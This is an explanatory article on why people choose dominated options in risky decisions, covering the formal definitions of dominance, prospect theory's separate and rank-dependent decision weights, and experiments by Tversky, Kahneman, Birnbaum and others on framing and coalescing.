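# Why people choose dominated options: framing, reference points, bounded rationality and emotion

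## What it means for one option to dominate another

In decision theory, one option dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect that counts and better in at least one. If two identical kettles cost £20 and £25, the cheaper one dominates, and hardly anybody who knows they are identical would buy the other. Researchers call it a dominance violation when a person chooses the dominated option or puts a higher value on it. Violations are rare when the comparison is as plain as with the kettles. They become common, and sometimes most people commit them, when seeing the dominance takes some arithmetic, when it emerges only across several decisions, or when people judge one option without the other in front of them.

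Economists and psychologists care about dominated choices because the standard theory of decisions under risk rules them out. That theory began with games of chance and described an ideal decision maker, but economists also use it to predict what real people do. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) lists the usual reasons: people pursue their goals fairly well and learn from experience, competition favours those who choose well, and the axioms are so appealing that a theory based on them should describe how people behave. Dominance is a hard test of these arguments because few axioms are more appealing and violating it can cost people money.

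### Attributes, states and probabilities

Start with options that carry no risk. Give each option a score on every attribute that matters, arranged so that higher is better. Option A Pareto-dominates option B when

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every attribute i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one.

A phone contract at £15 a month with 20 GB of data Pareto-dominates one at £18 with 20 GB. A contract at £12 with 10 GB neither dominates nor is dominated by either of these, since it is cheaper but has less data. Most pairs of options in ordinary life involve a similar trade-off, so dominance can't be used to choose between them.

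With risk, what a person gets depends on the state of the world, meaning the way things happen to turn out. A statewise dominates B when

A(s) ≥ B(s) in every state s, and A(s) > B(s) in at least one.

A ticket that pays £10 on heads and £4 on tails statewise dominates a ticket that pays £10 on heads and £3 on tails. This is Pareto dominance again, with states in place of attributes. Applying it doesn't require knowing the probabilities, so it works even for a coin that may be biased.

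Now take a ticket that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another that pays nothing on heads and £9 on tails. Neither statewise dominates, because each pays more on one side of the coin. But if the coin is fair, the choice is between an even chance of £10 and an even chance of £9, and a person who wants money has no reason to take the £9 ticket. First-order stochastic dominance covers such cases. It holds when

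P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every amount x, and P(A ≥ x) > P(B ≥ x) for at least one,

where P(A ≥ x) is the probability that A pays x or more.

Statewise dominance implies first-order stochastic dominance. If A pays at least as much as B in every state, then A reaches any amount x in every state in which B does, so A has at least as high a chance of reaching it. The implication also requires that the state in which A pays strictly more has some probability of happening. The coin tickets show that the converse is false. But whenever A stochastically dominates B, we can reassign the prizes to states, without changing either option's probabilities, so that A pays at least as much as B in every state. For example, if we swap the sides of the coin on the £9 ticket, the £10 ticket dominates it statewise.

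Swapping the sides is harmless only if the person doesn't care which state brings the money. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of burning down, at a loss of £50,000 to an owner worth £100,000. Considered only as payments, a free raffle ticket with an unrelated 1% chance of £10,000 stochastically dominates a policy that pays £9,000 after a fire. But it doesn't dominate when the owner's total wealth is counted, because the owner never falls below £59,000 with the policy and has nearly a 1% chance of ending at £50,000 with the raffle ticket. So the payoffs in the formula have to be everything the person ends up with, unless the rest of the person's wealth is unconnected with the gamble.

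A pair of lotteries from Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, shows how unobvious the relation can be. Lottery G+ gives a 5% chance of £12, a 5% chance of £14 and a 90% chance of £96. Lottery G− gives a 10% chance of £12, a 5% chance of £90 and an 85% chance of £96. Many people's eyes go to the £90. Working through the formula settles the matter:

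| Amount x | Chance of x or more with G+ | Chance of x or more with G− |
|---|---|---|
| £12 | 100% | 100% |
| £14 | 95% | 90% |
| £90 | 90% | 90% |
| £96 | 90% | 85% |

G+ is level or ahead in every row, so it dominates.

There is also a second-order version, which ranks more pairs at the price of an assumption about taste. Let F_A(t) be the probability that A pays t or less, and F_B(t) the same for B. A second-order dominates B when

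Option A second-order stochastically dominates option B if ∫ [F_B(t) − F_A(t)] dt ≥ 0, integrating from the lowest payoff up to x, for every x, with a strict inequality for at least one x. Here F_A and F_B are the cumulative distribution functions of the two options' payoffs.

When two options have the same average payoff, A second-order dominates B roughly when A's payoffs are less spread out. An 80% chance of $5 and a 40% chance of $10 both average $4, but the payoffs of the first are less spread out, so it second-order dominates the second. Anyone who is risk averse, meaning they dislike extra spread around the same average, should take the 80% chance of $5. Someone who enjoys a long shot will prefer the 40% chance of $10, and that preference is not a mistake.

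That makes second-order violations hard to interpret. In *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, Bruner (2007) objected that earlier experiments had reported them without measuring subjects' attitudes to risk. Bruner measured these attitudes separately, using choices for real money, and then offered subjects ten pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs. About 76% of the risk-averse subjects, and 96% of the very risk-averse ones, chose the second-order dominant lottery at least seven times out of ten. Bruner attributed the violations largely to random error. When the order isn't specified, "stochastic dominance" usually means first-order dominance, and a taste for risk can't explain violations of that kind.

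### Why so few people dispute the rule

The standard theory of choice under risk is expected utility. A person attaches a utility u(x) to each amount of money x and ranks options by the average utility, weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The curvature of u describes a person's attitude to risk. A person is risk averse if each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, and risk seeking if it adds more.

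Any such person obeys first-order dominance, so long as utility rises with money. To see why, put the possible amounts in increasing order, from x₁ up to xₙ, and rearrange the sum:

EU = u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]·P(X ≥ x₂) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]·P(X ≥ xₙ).

Each square bracket is the utility gained by climbing one step up the ladder of amounts, and it is positive. A dominating option has at least as good a chance of reaching every step and a better chance of reaching some step, so its expected utility is higher. For the two lotteries above, G+ beats G− by

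0.05·[u(14) − u(12)] + 0.05·[u(96) − u(90)].

If A stochastically dominates B, everyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers more money to less will rank A above B, whether they avoid risk or seek it. Conversely, if all such people would rank A above B, then A stochastically dominates B. Dominance therefore covers all the rankings on which such people must agree, whatever their tastes for risk.

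Tversky and Kahneman trace expected utility theory to four main assumptions. Cancellation means ignoring any state in which the options give the same outcome. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Invariance means that the choice doesn't depend on how the options are described. The fourth is dominance, "perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice". After Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 produced counter-examples to cancellation, several theorists dropped it. Others dropped transitivity, but both groups generally kept dominance and invariance. Tversky and Kahneman considered these two principles essential to a theory of rational choice. Because people violate them too, they argued, dropping the other assumptions cannot make the theory an accurate description of behaviour.

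The ban on stochastically dominated options also has support from outside this tradition. The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks that maximising expected value goes wrong with tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, since it can require a person to give up a near-certain large good for a vanishing chance of an enormous one. But in *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) keeps the ban and holds that it is better justified than the expectation rule. Part of the reason is that the ban restricts choice so little, which also makes violations hard to defend. Taken alone, stochastic dominance does not rank a sure £40 against an even chance of £100, and it seems to leave people free to take as much or as little risk as they like.

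### What researchers count as a violation

The strongest evidence comes from people who see both options and choose the worse one. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues offered online participants the lotteries G+ and G− as boxes of 20 tickets, and 68% chose G−, the worse lottery. Another group saw the same lotteries, with the same prizes and odds, laid out side by side so that each ticket in one could be compared with a ticket in the other. Seventeen tickets paid £96 in both lotteries. The other three paid £96, £14 and £12 in G+, and £90, £12 and £12 in G−. In this group, 18% chose G−.

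Dominance is transparent when a person can see it in the display without recombining or calculating anything, as in the ticket-by-ticket layout, and hidden otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman had found the same contrast decades earlier with lotteries on coloured marbles, where every respondent avoided the worse lottery in the transparent version. They add that a sophisticated chooser might notice dominance that most people miss. That seems right, so a display that hides dominance from students may not hide it from an actuary. A violation rate therefore depends on both the display and the population, and a figure such as "68% of people violate dominance" is nearly meaningless unless both are specified.

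Prices are a different, weaker kind of evidence. In *Violations of Dominance in Pricing Judgments* (Mellers, Weiss and Birnbaum, 1992), people priced gambles. One gave a 95% chance of $96 and otherwise nothing; another gave a 95% chance of $96 and otherwise $24. Of those asked to price from a buyer's point of view, 53% priced the first gamble higher than the second and 34% priced it lower. The figures were 60% and 25% from a neutral point of view, and 36% and 36% from a seller's. These people priced each gamble separately and did not choose the worse one in a direct comparison, so the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the prices.

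How serious an error it is to price the worse option higher depends on the study's design. When one person prices both gambles, as in this experiment, the two prices contradict each other, and the person would presumably want to correct one of them. Other studies show each option to a different group, so no participant sees both. A higher average price for the worse option then shows that something is wrong with how people value single options, but it doesn't show that any individual ranked the two incorrectly, since each person priced only one.

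The remaining form of dominance involves several choices, none of them bad by itself. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions at once, one about gains and one about losses. Seventy-three per cent chose a combination that left them, at the same odds, $10 worse off in each outcome than a combination that only 3% chose. They did so because they made each decision without considering the other, a habit called narrow bracketing. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study the general case mathematically. In their model, a person groups sources of income into brackets, weighs the risks within each bracket together, and then adds up the results across brackets. Coarser brackets make it easier for that person to satisfy dominance. If all the sources are in a single bracket, the problem reduces to an ordinary choice between total incomes.

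These forms call for different remedies. A clearer display may help someone who chose G−, but it won't help a buyer who never sees the better gamble or someone who makes the two decisions a month apart.

### Cases that strain the definition

All of this assumes that the analyst knows whether more or less of each attribute is better. That is usually safe for money, since people can give away what they do not want, but not for many other things. A person who likes two sugars in their tea does not violate dominance by turning down a cup with four. The analyst can instead score each cup by how close it is to the amount of sugar the person likes best. But people differ in what they like best, so the cup that dominates for one drinker can be dominated for another. Even a lower price does not always count as better. A shopper who does not know that the kettles are identical may choose the £25 one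 because they take the higher price as a sign of better workmanship. Given what that shopper believes, the cheaper kettle does not dominate.

A harder problem arises when the analyst leaves out an attribute that matters to the person choosing. A tenant may turn down a flat that is larger, cheaper and nearer to work than another because a friend lives downstairs from the other one. If the analyst compares only size, rent and distance, the tenant's choice looks dominated. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) makes the general point that no one can judge a preference against an objective standard without knowing the person's goals, and that most theorists therefore test whether preferences are consistent with one another. Similarly, a player in an ultimatum game who rejects a low offer leaves both sides with nothing, which is a dominated choice if only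 money counts but may be a sound one if fairness counts too.

This defence can excuse any choice if the analyst is free to invent an attribute on which the chosen option is better. Lotteries for money are useful to researchers partly because the options differ only in amounts and probabilities, which leaves little room for invention. If people chose G− for something they valued other than money, they should still choose it when the tickets are lined up, since the lottery has not changed. The share choosing it fell from 68% to 18%, which suggests that most people who had chosen it wanted money and misjudged which option offered more. Some of the remaining 18% may have been inattentive, and some may have had reasons for their choice.

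The attraction effect, also called the decoy effect or asymmetric dominance effect, is a shift in preference caused by adding a dominated option. Suppose someone is choosing between laptop A, with a speed rating of 8 and 6 hours of battery, and laptop B, with a rating of 5 and 10 hours. Now add laptop Z, with a rating of 7 and 5 hours. A dominates Z because it is better on both counts, but B does not because it is slower than Z. Colman, Pulford and Crombie, in *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games?*, describe the usual result, which is that having an option like Z available tends to strengthen the preference for A. This looks like a violation of dominance but mostly is not one, because hardly anybody chooses Z.

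The effect can violate another principle, regularity, under which adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. Researchers dispute whether this is irrational. Gerasimou (2015), in *Partially Dominant Choice*, gives a rule that produces the effect from preferences that never change. A chooser who cannot rank A against B takes an option that is no worse than anything on the menu and better than at least one other option. With only A and B available, neither is better than the other, and the chooser may take either. If Z is added, and it is worse than A but not worse than B, the chooser takes A. A person following this rule uses dominance as a tie-breaker and never picks a dominated option. Koscielniak and Tyszka (2019), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Matter! Review of Literature on the Asymmetric Dominance Effect*, report the effect in fields as different as politics and law, and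 leave open whether it is a failure of reason or an adaptive way to choose.

### A provisional list of causes

If people want more money and still take less, something has to explain it. Kourouxous and Bauer (2019), in *Violations of Dominance in Decision-Making*, reviewed work from business, psychology and economics and sorted it by leading cause. Their list has five entries:

- framing, the effect of describing the same options in different words or layouts;
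- reference points, the levels from which people count outcomes as gains or losses;
- certainty effects, the extra weight that people give to what is certain over what is merely probable;
- bounded rationality, the limits on people's knowledge, attention and capacity to calculate;
- emotional responses.

The review also sorts violations by kind, and includes second-order ones, some of which may be nothing more than a taste for risk.

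The list is a serviceable starting point, but its causes overlap. The choice of G− belongs under framing because a new layout removes most of the violations. It belongs equally under bounded rationality because a person with unlimited capacity to calculate would not need the new layout. Framing can also shift a reference point, as when a description presents the same result as lives saved or as lives lost, and it can make an uncertain result seem certain. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game in which players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and had to choose their second-stage option beforehand. Seventy-four per cent chose a "sure" $30 over an 80% chance of $45. In a single-stage description, the same option was a 25% chance of $30, and 42% chose it. One could classify this result under certainty or framing, so the number of studies under each heading is a poor guide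 to which cause does the most harm.

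## How prospect theory treats dominated gambles

Expected utility cannot explain why anyone would choose a dominated gamble, so researchers have looked for other theories to describe real choices. The best known is prospect theory. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) kept the idea that a person scores each gamble and takes the one with the highest score, but they based the score on gains and losses instead of total wealth and replaced probabilities with decision weights. Even in this original version, the decision weights could give a dominated gamble a higher score than the gamble that dominates it.

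### Editing, value and weight

In the 1979 theory a choice has two phases. The first is editing, in which the person puts the options into a simpler form. They code each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they have now. They merge branches that pay the same amount, so that two separate 1% chances of $100 become a 2% chance of $100. They cross out whatever the options have in common, they may round awkward numbers, and they discard any option they can see is dominated. In the second phase they score what is left. A gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing has the value

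V = w(p)·v(x) + w(q)·v(y).

If a gamble can only lead to gains, or only to losses, the formula differs slightly. The person first sets aside the amount they are sure to gain or lose, then applies a weight only to any further amount they might gain or lose.

The value function v turns money into subjective value, with v(0) = 0. It flattens in both directions, so the difference between gaining $100 and gaining $200 feels larger than the difference between gaining $1,100 and gaining $1,200, and likewise for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. This property, called loss aversion, would explain why people commonly refuse a fair bet on a coin. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted v(x) = x^0.88 to gains and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 to losses, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

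The weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, but it overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and high ones. Tversky and Kahneman explain this shape by supposing that people are most sensitive to changes in probability near impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 0.9 to 1 therefore matters more to them than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. Overweighting small probabilities would also help explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

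Tversky and Kahneman tested this idea on 156 money managers at a workshop, who chose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. In this choice, 68% took the sure $25,000. When both options instead paid nothing for a change below 30 points, 77% took the bet with the $75,000 prize. Overall, 53% made both choices. This switch violates expected utility theory, because both options were altered in the same way. Decision weights can explain it, since a small chance of getting nothing weighs more heavily against a certainty than against a bet that is already risky.

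For worked examples we need an actual curve. The one that Tversky and Kahneman fitted is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains.

It gives w(0.05) ≈ 0.132 and w(0.10) ≈ 0.186.

### How separate weights favour the worse gamble

Compare a 10% chance of $100 with a gamble that gives a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. The plain 10% chance dominates, since the only difference is a dollar missing from one of the prizes. Take v(x) = x to keep the arithmetic simple. The better gamble scores

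0.186 × 100 ≈ 18.6,

and the worse one scores

0.132 × 100 + 0.132 × 99 ≈ 26.2.

The formula gives the worse gamble a much higher score. Each 5% chance gets a weight of 0.132, for a total of about 0.263, while the undivided 10% chance gets only 0.186. The missing dollar is far too little to offset the extra weight created by splitting the probability. The smaller prize could fall from $99 to $42 and the worse gamble would still score higher. It also scores higher with the curved value function instead of v(x) = x, at about 15.1 compared with 10.7 for the better gamble.

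A different weighting curve would not solve the problem. Suppose that for some p and q, the separate weights w(p) + w(q) add up to more than w(p + q). Then splitting a prize with probability p + q into two branches and taking a cent off one of them makes the gamble worse but raises its score. If the separate weights add up to less than w(p + q), splitting the prize and adding a cent to one branch makes the gamble better but lowers its score. The formula avoids both errors only if w(p) + w(q) always equals w(p + q), and an increasing w with w(1) = 1 can do that only if w(p) = p. The decision weights are then just probabilities, and the theory can no longer explain the money managers' choices.

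### Discarding dominated options first

Kahneman and Tversky knew that, unless equal branches were merged, prospect theory would value two 1% chances of $100 more than a 2% chance of $100, a prediction Kahneman thought plainly wrong. *Evidence against prospect theories in gambles with positive, negative, and mixed consequences* (Birnbaum, 2006) quotes his recollection that they had imagined an ambitious graduate student hunting for flaws and had added editing operations, including the merging of equal branches, to make that student's life difficult.

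Merging works only when the prizes are equal. If both prizes in the worse gamble were $100, the person would merge them and the score would be 18.6. If one prize is $99, the two stay separate and the score is 26.2. Lowering one prize by a dollar therefore raises the gamble's score by more than seven. Someone who rounds $99 up to $100 would avoid this error, but few people would round $90 up to $100, and the formula also goes wrong with a $90 prize.

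The other defence was the rule that people discard dominated options before they assign values to the rest. This fits the evidence that people avoid lotteries that are transparently dominated. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that a person chooses either by detecting that one option dominates the other or by comparing their values. On this account, someone who doesn't notice the dominance compares the values and may take the worse gamble.

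The rule has no effect, however, when the two gambles aren't offered together. Suppose there is also a sure $22, and v(x) = x as before. A person choosing between the worse gamble and $22 takes the gamble, because 26.2 is more than 22. If the choice is between $22 and the better gamble, they take the $22, because 22 is more than 18.6. Neither choice includes a dominated option, so they have nothing to discard. But when offered both gambles together, they notice the dominance and take the better one. Their preferences are therefore circular, and someone could charge them a small fee for each trade around the circle. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their theory allowed such indirect violations of dominance.

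Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, report that most economists found the editing rule an unsatisfactory ad hoc fix and that applied work rarely uses it. The rule also doesn't specify when people will notice dominance. Tversky and Kahneman conceded in 1992 that there was no formal theory of framing, so an analyst who uses the rule has to decide case by case whether a display makes dominance clear enough for people to notice it.

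### Weights that depend on rank

In 1982, the economist John Quiggin proposed a different remedy, changing the weighting itself. He thought that any theory of risk meant to fit with the rest of economics had to satisfy transitivity and dominance, rules that "command virtually unanimous assent" even from people who sometimes break them. His formula differs only slightly from the 1979 one, applying w to the chance of getting at least a given amount rather than to the chance of each prize. Tversky and Kahneman built this into their 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, and applied it to gains and losses separately.

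The weight of a gain is then

w(chance of at least this much) − w(chance of strictly more).

In the example, the $100 prize in the worse gamble still has weight w(0.05) ≈ 0.132, but the $99 prize now has weight w(0.10) − w(0.05) ≈ 0.055. The two weights add up to w(0.10), the weight of the undivided 10% chance, so splitting the chance adds no weight.

| | 10% chance of $100 | 5% chance of $100 and 5% chance of $99 |
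|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | $10.00 | $9.95 |
| Score with separate weights | 18.63 | 26.19 |
| Score with cumulative weights | 18.63 | 18.58 |

The better gamble is now valued higher by about 0.055, which is the one-dollar difference between the gambles multiplied by the weight of the branch where they differ. The formula is called rank-dependent because a prize's weight depends on its rank among the prizes as well as on its probability. Here two prizes with the same 5% chance have weights of 0.132 and 0.055.

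Dominance holds in general for the same reason as under expected utility. Written as a climb up the ladder of amounts, the score is

V = v(x₁) + [v(x₂) − v(x₁)]·w(P(X ≥ x₂)) + … + [v(xₙ) − v(xₙ₋₁)]·w(P(X ≥ xₙ)).

The only changes are that v replaces u and that w applies to the chance of reaching each step. Since v and w are both increasing, the dominating gamble still scores higher, whatever their exact shapes. For the lotteries G+ and G− the advantage of G+ is

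[w(0.95) − w(0.90)]·[v(14) − v(12)] + [w(0.90) − w(0.85)]·[v(96) − v(90)],

and both terms have to be positive.

Losses are weighted the same way, but starting with the worst. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a player rolls a die and wins that number of dollars if it is even or loses that number if it is odd. If w⁻ is the weighting function for losses, the loss of $5 gets the weight w⁻(1/6), the loss of $3 gets w⁻(1/3) − w⁻(1/6), and the loss of $1 gets w⁻(1/2) − w⁻(1/3). When a gamble has both gains and losses, the weights needn't add up to one. Dominance still holds, because moving to a dominating gamble can't lower the score of either the gains or the losses and must raise at least one.

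The two versions of the theory barely differ for most simple gambles, and they agree on every two-outcome gamble if gains and losses share one weighting function. Researchers have mostly estimated the curves from two-outcome gambles, so much of the evidence for prospect theory has no bearing on whether weights depend on rank.

### Testing whether rank matters

Bernheim and Sprenger tested rank dependence directly, using lotteries that pay X with probability p, Y with probability q, and Z otherwise. If Y rises by a small amount m, some cut k in Z will leave the person indifferent between the old lottery and the new one. The more weight Y carries relative to Z, the larger k is.

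The test varies X, which is the same in both lotteries. If probabilities are weighted separately, k should stay the same, but if the weights are cumulative, k should jump when X crosses Y, because Y changes rank. While X is the top prize, Y has weight w(p + q) − w(p). Once X drops below Y, Y is the top prize and has weight w(q). Z is the lowest prize throughout, so its weight doesn't change.

In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) describes the main experiment as using Y = $24, Z = $18, m = $5 and q = 0.3, with p at 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6. X was between $30 and $34 when it was the top prize and between $19 and $23 when it was the middle one. If p = 0.4 and v(x) = x, then with the 1992 weights k should be about $1.76 when X is the top prize and about $3.41 when it is the middle one. With separate weights, k should be $5 in both cases, since Y and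 Z each have a 30% chance.

In cumulative prospect theory, the weight people give to a payoff's probability depends on how that payoff ranks among the others. Bernheim and Sprenger tested this using gambles with three possible payoffs, X, Y and Z. They raised Y and measured k, the cut in Z that left people indifferent between the new gamble and the original. Under a conventional calibration of the theory, k should fall by between 22% and 46% when X rises past Y. In the experiment, k changed by between −3% and +3%, and Bernheim and Sprenger could rule out changes in weight larger than 7% with 95% confidence.

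These subjects may simply have had a nearly straight weighting function, in which case rank would make no difference. To check, Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities while keeping the ranks fixed. The answers implied a clearly bent curve, about 19% flatter between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. Cumulative prospect theory can't accommodate this curve alongside the subjects' responses to rank, which implied a straight line.

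Separate weights fit these answers better, so Bernheim and Sprenger tested whether people also commit the violations that separate weights imply. They asked for certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a lottery. They split one prize into two slightly different ones, X + ε and X − ε, each with half the original probability. Separate weights implied that the split lottery would be worth noticeably more than the unsplit one, as in the $99 example. Cumulative weights implied practically no difference when ε was tiny. People valued the split lottery less. This can also violate dominance, but in the opposite direction. For example, someone might value a 10% chance of $100 above a 5% chance of $100 plus a 5% chance of $101. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with more outcomes because such lotteries are harder to understand.

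### The replies

Supporters of rank dependence responded within months. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, argued that the experiment had captured rules of thumb rather than preferences. Wakker, who developed the case at length, argued that the changes in payoff were too small to be worth careful thought, and that subjects could ignore X because it was the same in both lotteries. Anyone who ignored X would respond to the other probabilities but not to the rank of X, which closely matches the data.

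Bernheim and Sprenger anticipated the objection that people cross out prizes the lotteries share. In a supplementary experiment, they added m to X and took k from both Y and Z, so that the lotteries had no prize in common, and again found no sign of rank dependence. This seems to answer that objection well, but not the one about small stakes, because m was only $4. Even in the main experiment, a 30% chance of a $5 improvement is worth $1.50 on average.

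Wakker points instead to a 2007 study by Enrico Diecidue, Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg, which used larger differences and mostly supported rank dependence, though it also found weights that changed when ranks did not. The size of those differences is disputed. Wakker first put the smallest at €20. In a later note, *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (Wakker 2024), he counts in guilders, worth less than half as much, and arrives at an average of about $13 in 2021 money. Bernheim and Sprenger consider the differences in the two experiments similar. With Rebecca Royer, they repeated part of their test and defended the original finding in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger 2022). According to Wakker, they mostly raised the prizes and left the differences at $5. The one paid choice with a $20 difference hinted at rank dependence, but they reported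 no statistical test of it.

Two other objections concern what should replace the cumulative theory. Every prize in the main experiment was a gain, and for such lotteries the 1979 theory sets aside the sure amount before evaluating the rest, so the formula that Bernheim and Sprenger call prospect theory is not quite Kahneman and Tversky's. Wakker's survey also found three papers in which people mostly disliked having more outcomes, nine in which they mostly liked it, and five in which the two were about equally common. Some of the nine used the cleanest test, which describes the same lottery with one branch either whole or split. These results make a general dislike of extra outcomes doubtful, though they don't restore the case for rank dependence.

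In their 2023 response, Bernheim and Sprenger complained that Wakker had misunderstood their comparison between responses to rank and responses to probability. Wakker admitted he had missed that the comparison did not rely on the disputed estimates of their subjects' value and weighting curves, but he stood by the rest of his criticism. People seem to ignore rank when the differences are small and they face many similar questions. It is not yet known whether they would ignore it with more at stake.

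### Too many violations or none

Neither version of the theory gets dominated choices right. Separate weights at least favour G−, the dominated lottery that most people choose. With v(x) = x, they give about 71.7 to G+ and 76.8 to G−. But they also favour dominated gambles that nobody would want. Wakker constructs a lottery with 100 equally likely outcomes, where one pays nothing and the other 99 pay slightly different amounts just above $1. With the 1992 estimates, separate weights make this lottery worth a sure $6.90, more than six times the most it can pay, because each 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055 and 99 of those add up to nearly 5.5. An editing step wouldn't reliably prevent this, because people who failed to notice that $5 beats every prize in the lottery could still choose the lottery over a sure $5.

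The cumulative theory avoids these absurdities, but it can't explain why people choose G− either. Tversky and Kahneman admitted in 1992 that it could no longer explain the hidden violations they had reported six years earlier. Adjusting the curves doesn't help, because the theory satisfies dominance for any increasing v and w. One could add random error to the theory, and some violations surely are slips. But if people preferred G+ and slipped only at random, no more than half of them should choose G−. In the experiment by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, 68% chose it, and Birnbaum found that between 72% and 84% chose dominated gambles built on the same pattern.

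## Framing that hides the better gamble

Most people choose the dominated lottery G− over G+, but few do so when they can compare the two ticket by ticket. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar reversal in 1986, using lotteries that people played by drawing a marble from a box. Each lottery had its own box, and the colour of the marble decided the payoff. They offered 88 people this choice:

| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
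|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

B wins $15 more than A on a green marble and loses $5 less on a blue one. The other colours pay the same in both. All 88 people chose B. Another 124 people had this choice instead:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
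| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

C and D are the same lotteries as A and B. C is A with the blue and yellow marbles combined, because both colours lose $15. D is B with the red and green marbles combined, because both win $45. Participants knew that one in ten of them would play their choice for real, yet 58% chose C, the dominated lottery. Most also put a higher cash value on C than on D. A branch is a payoff and its probability, as displayed. Coalescing means combining branches that pay the same amount, and splitting is the reverse.

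Tversky and Kahneman concluded that everyone obeys dominance when it is transparent, but that people may violate it when the display makes the worse option look better in a particular event. Here that event is drawing a green marble, which wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D. The comparison misleads because the boxes hold different numbers of red and yellow marbles, so the colours don't stand for the same events. Tversky and Kahneman likened the effect to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make the shorter of two lines look longer. Drawing a rectangle around the lines lets a viewer infer which one is longer, just as matching the colours lets a person infer which lottery is better without valuing either.

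*Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles* (Birnbaum, 2004) pointed out two weaknesses in this evidence. With 124 people, 58% is not reliably more than half, so the second display may have confused people into choosing at random. The displays also differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Merging the branches changed which colours matched, and it left C with two ways to win and one to lose, and D with one way to win and two to lose.

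### A recipe for violations

In 1997 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum published a recipe for constructing pairs of gambles in which Birnbaum's theory predicted that most people would choose the dominated one. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) tested it in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*. G+ and G− come from this recipe. Both are built from a gamble, G0, that gives a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96.

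- Split the 10% chance of $12 into two 5% chances, and raise one of the two prizes to $14. This makes G+, which is better than G0.
- Split the 90% chance of $96 into an 85% chance and a 5% chance, and lower the prize on the 5% branch to $90. This makes G−, which is worse than G0.

Transitivity and two further principles together rule out a preference for G−. Outcome monotonicity holds that raising one prize, with everything else unchanged, improves a gamble. Coalescing, taken as a principle, holds that merging or splitting branches with equal prizes makes no difference to a gamble's value. The proof takes three steps:

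1. By coalescing, G0 is exactly as good as a gamble with two 5% chances of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. G+ pays $14 in place of one of the $12 prizes, so by outcome monotonicity G+ is better than G0.
2. By coalescing again, G0 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $96 and an 85% chance of $96. G− pays $90 on the 5% branch, so by outcome monotonicity G− is worse than G0.
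3. By transitivity, G+ is better than G−.

So anyone who prefers G− breaks at least one of the three principles.

In Birnbaum and Navarrete's experiment, 100 undergraduates chose between the gambles in four such pairs, mixed in with more than a hundred other choices. Between 61% and 73% chose the dominated gamble in each pair, with an average of 70%. On twelve check questions where the dominance was obvious, the dominated gamble was chosen 4% of the time. Forty-one students chose the dominated gamble in all four pairs, compared with about six expected from guessing. The students also wrote down how much they would pay to get their preferred gamble instead of the other. On balance, they offered about $8 to get the dominated gamble, although its average payoff was 15 to 40 cents lower.

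To find out which principle people break, a researcher can split the branches again until both gambles have the same four probabilities:

| | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+, split | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| G−, split | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

In split form, outcome monotonicity alone is enough to identify the better gamble. In Birnbaum's 2004 experiments, which involved 3,440 people and twelve versions of the display, an average of 12% chose the dominated gamble in split form and 64% chose it in merged form. Most people therefore respect outcome monotonicity, which leaves violations of coalescing or transitivity as possible explanations for the merged-form choices.

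Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested coalescing directly. They asked 401 people to choose between G+ and its split version, which are the same lottery, and let them say they were indifferent. Only 132 said so, while 214 preferred the split version and 55 preferred the merged one.

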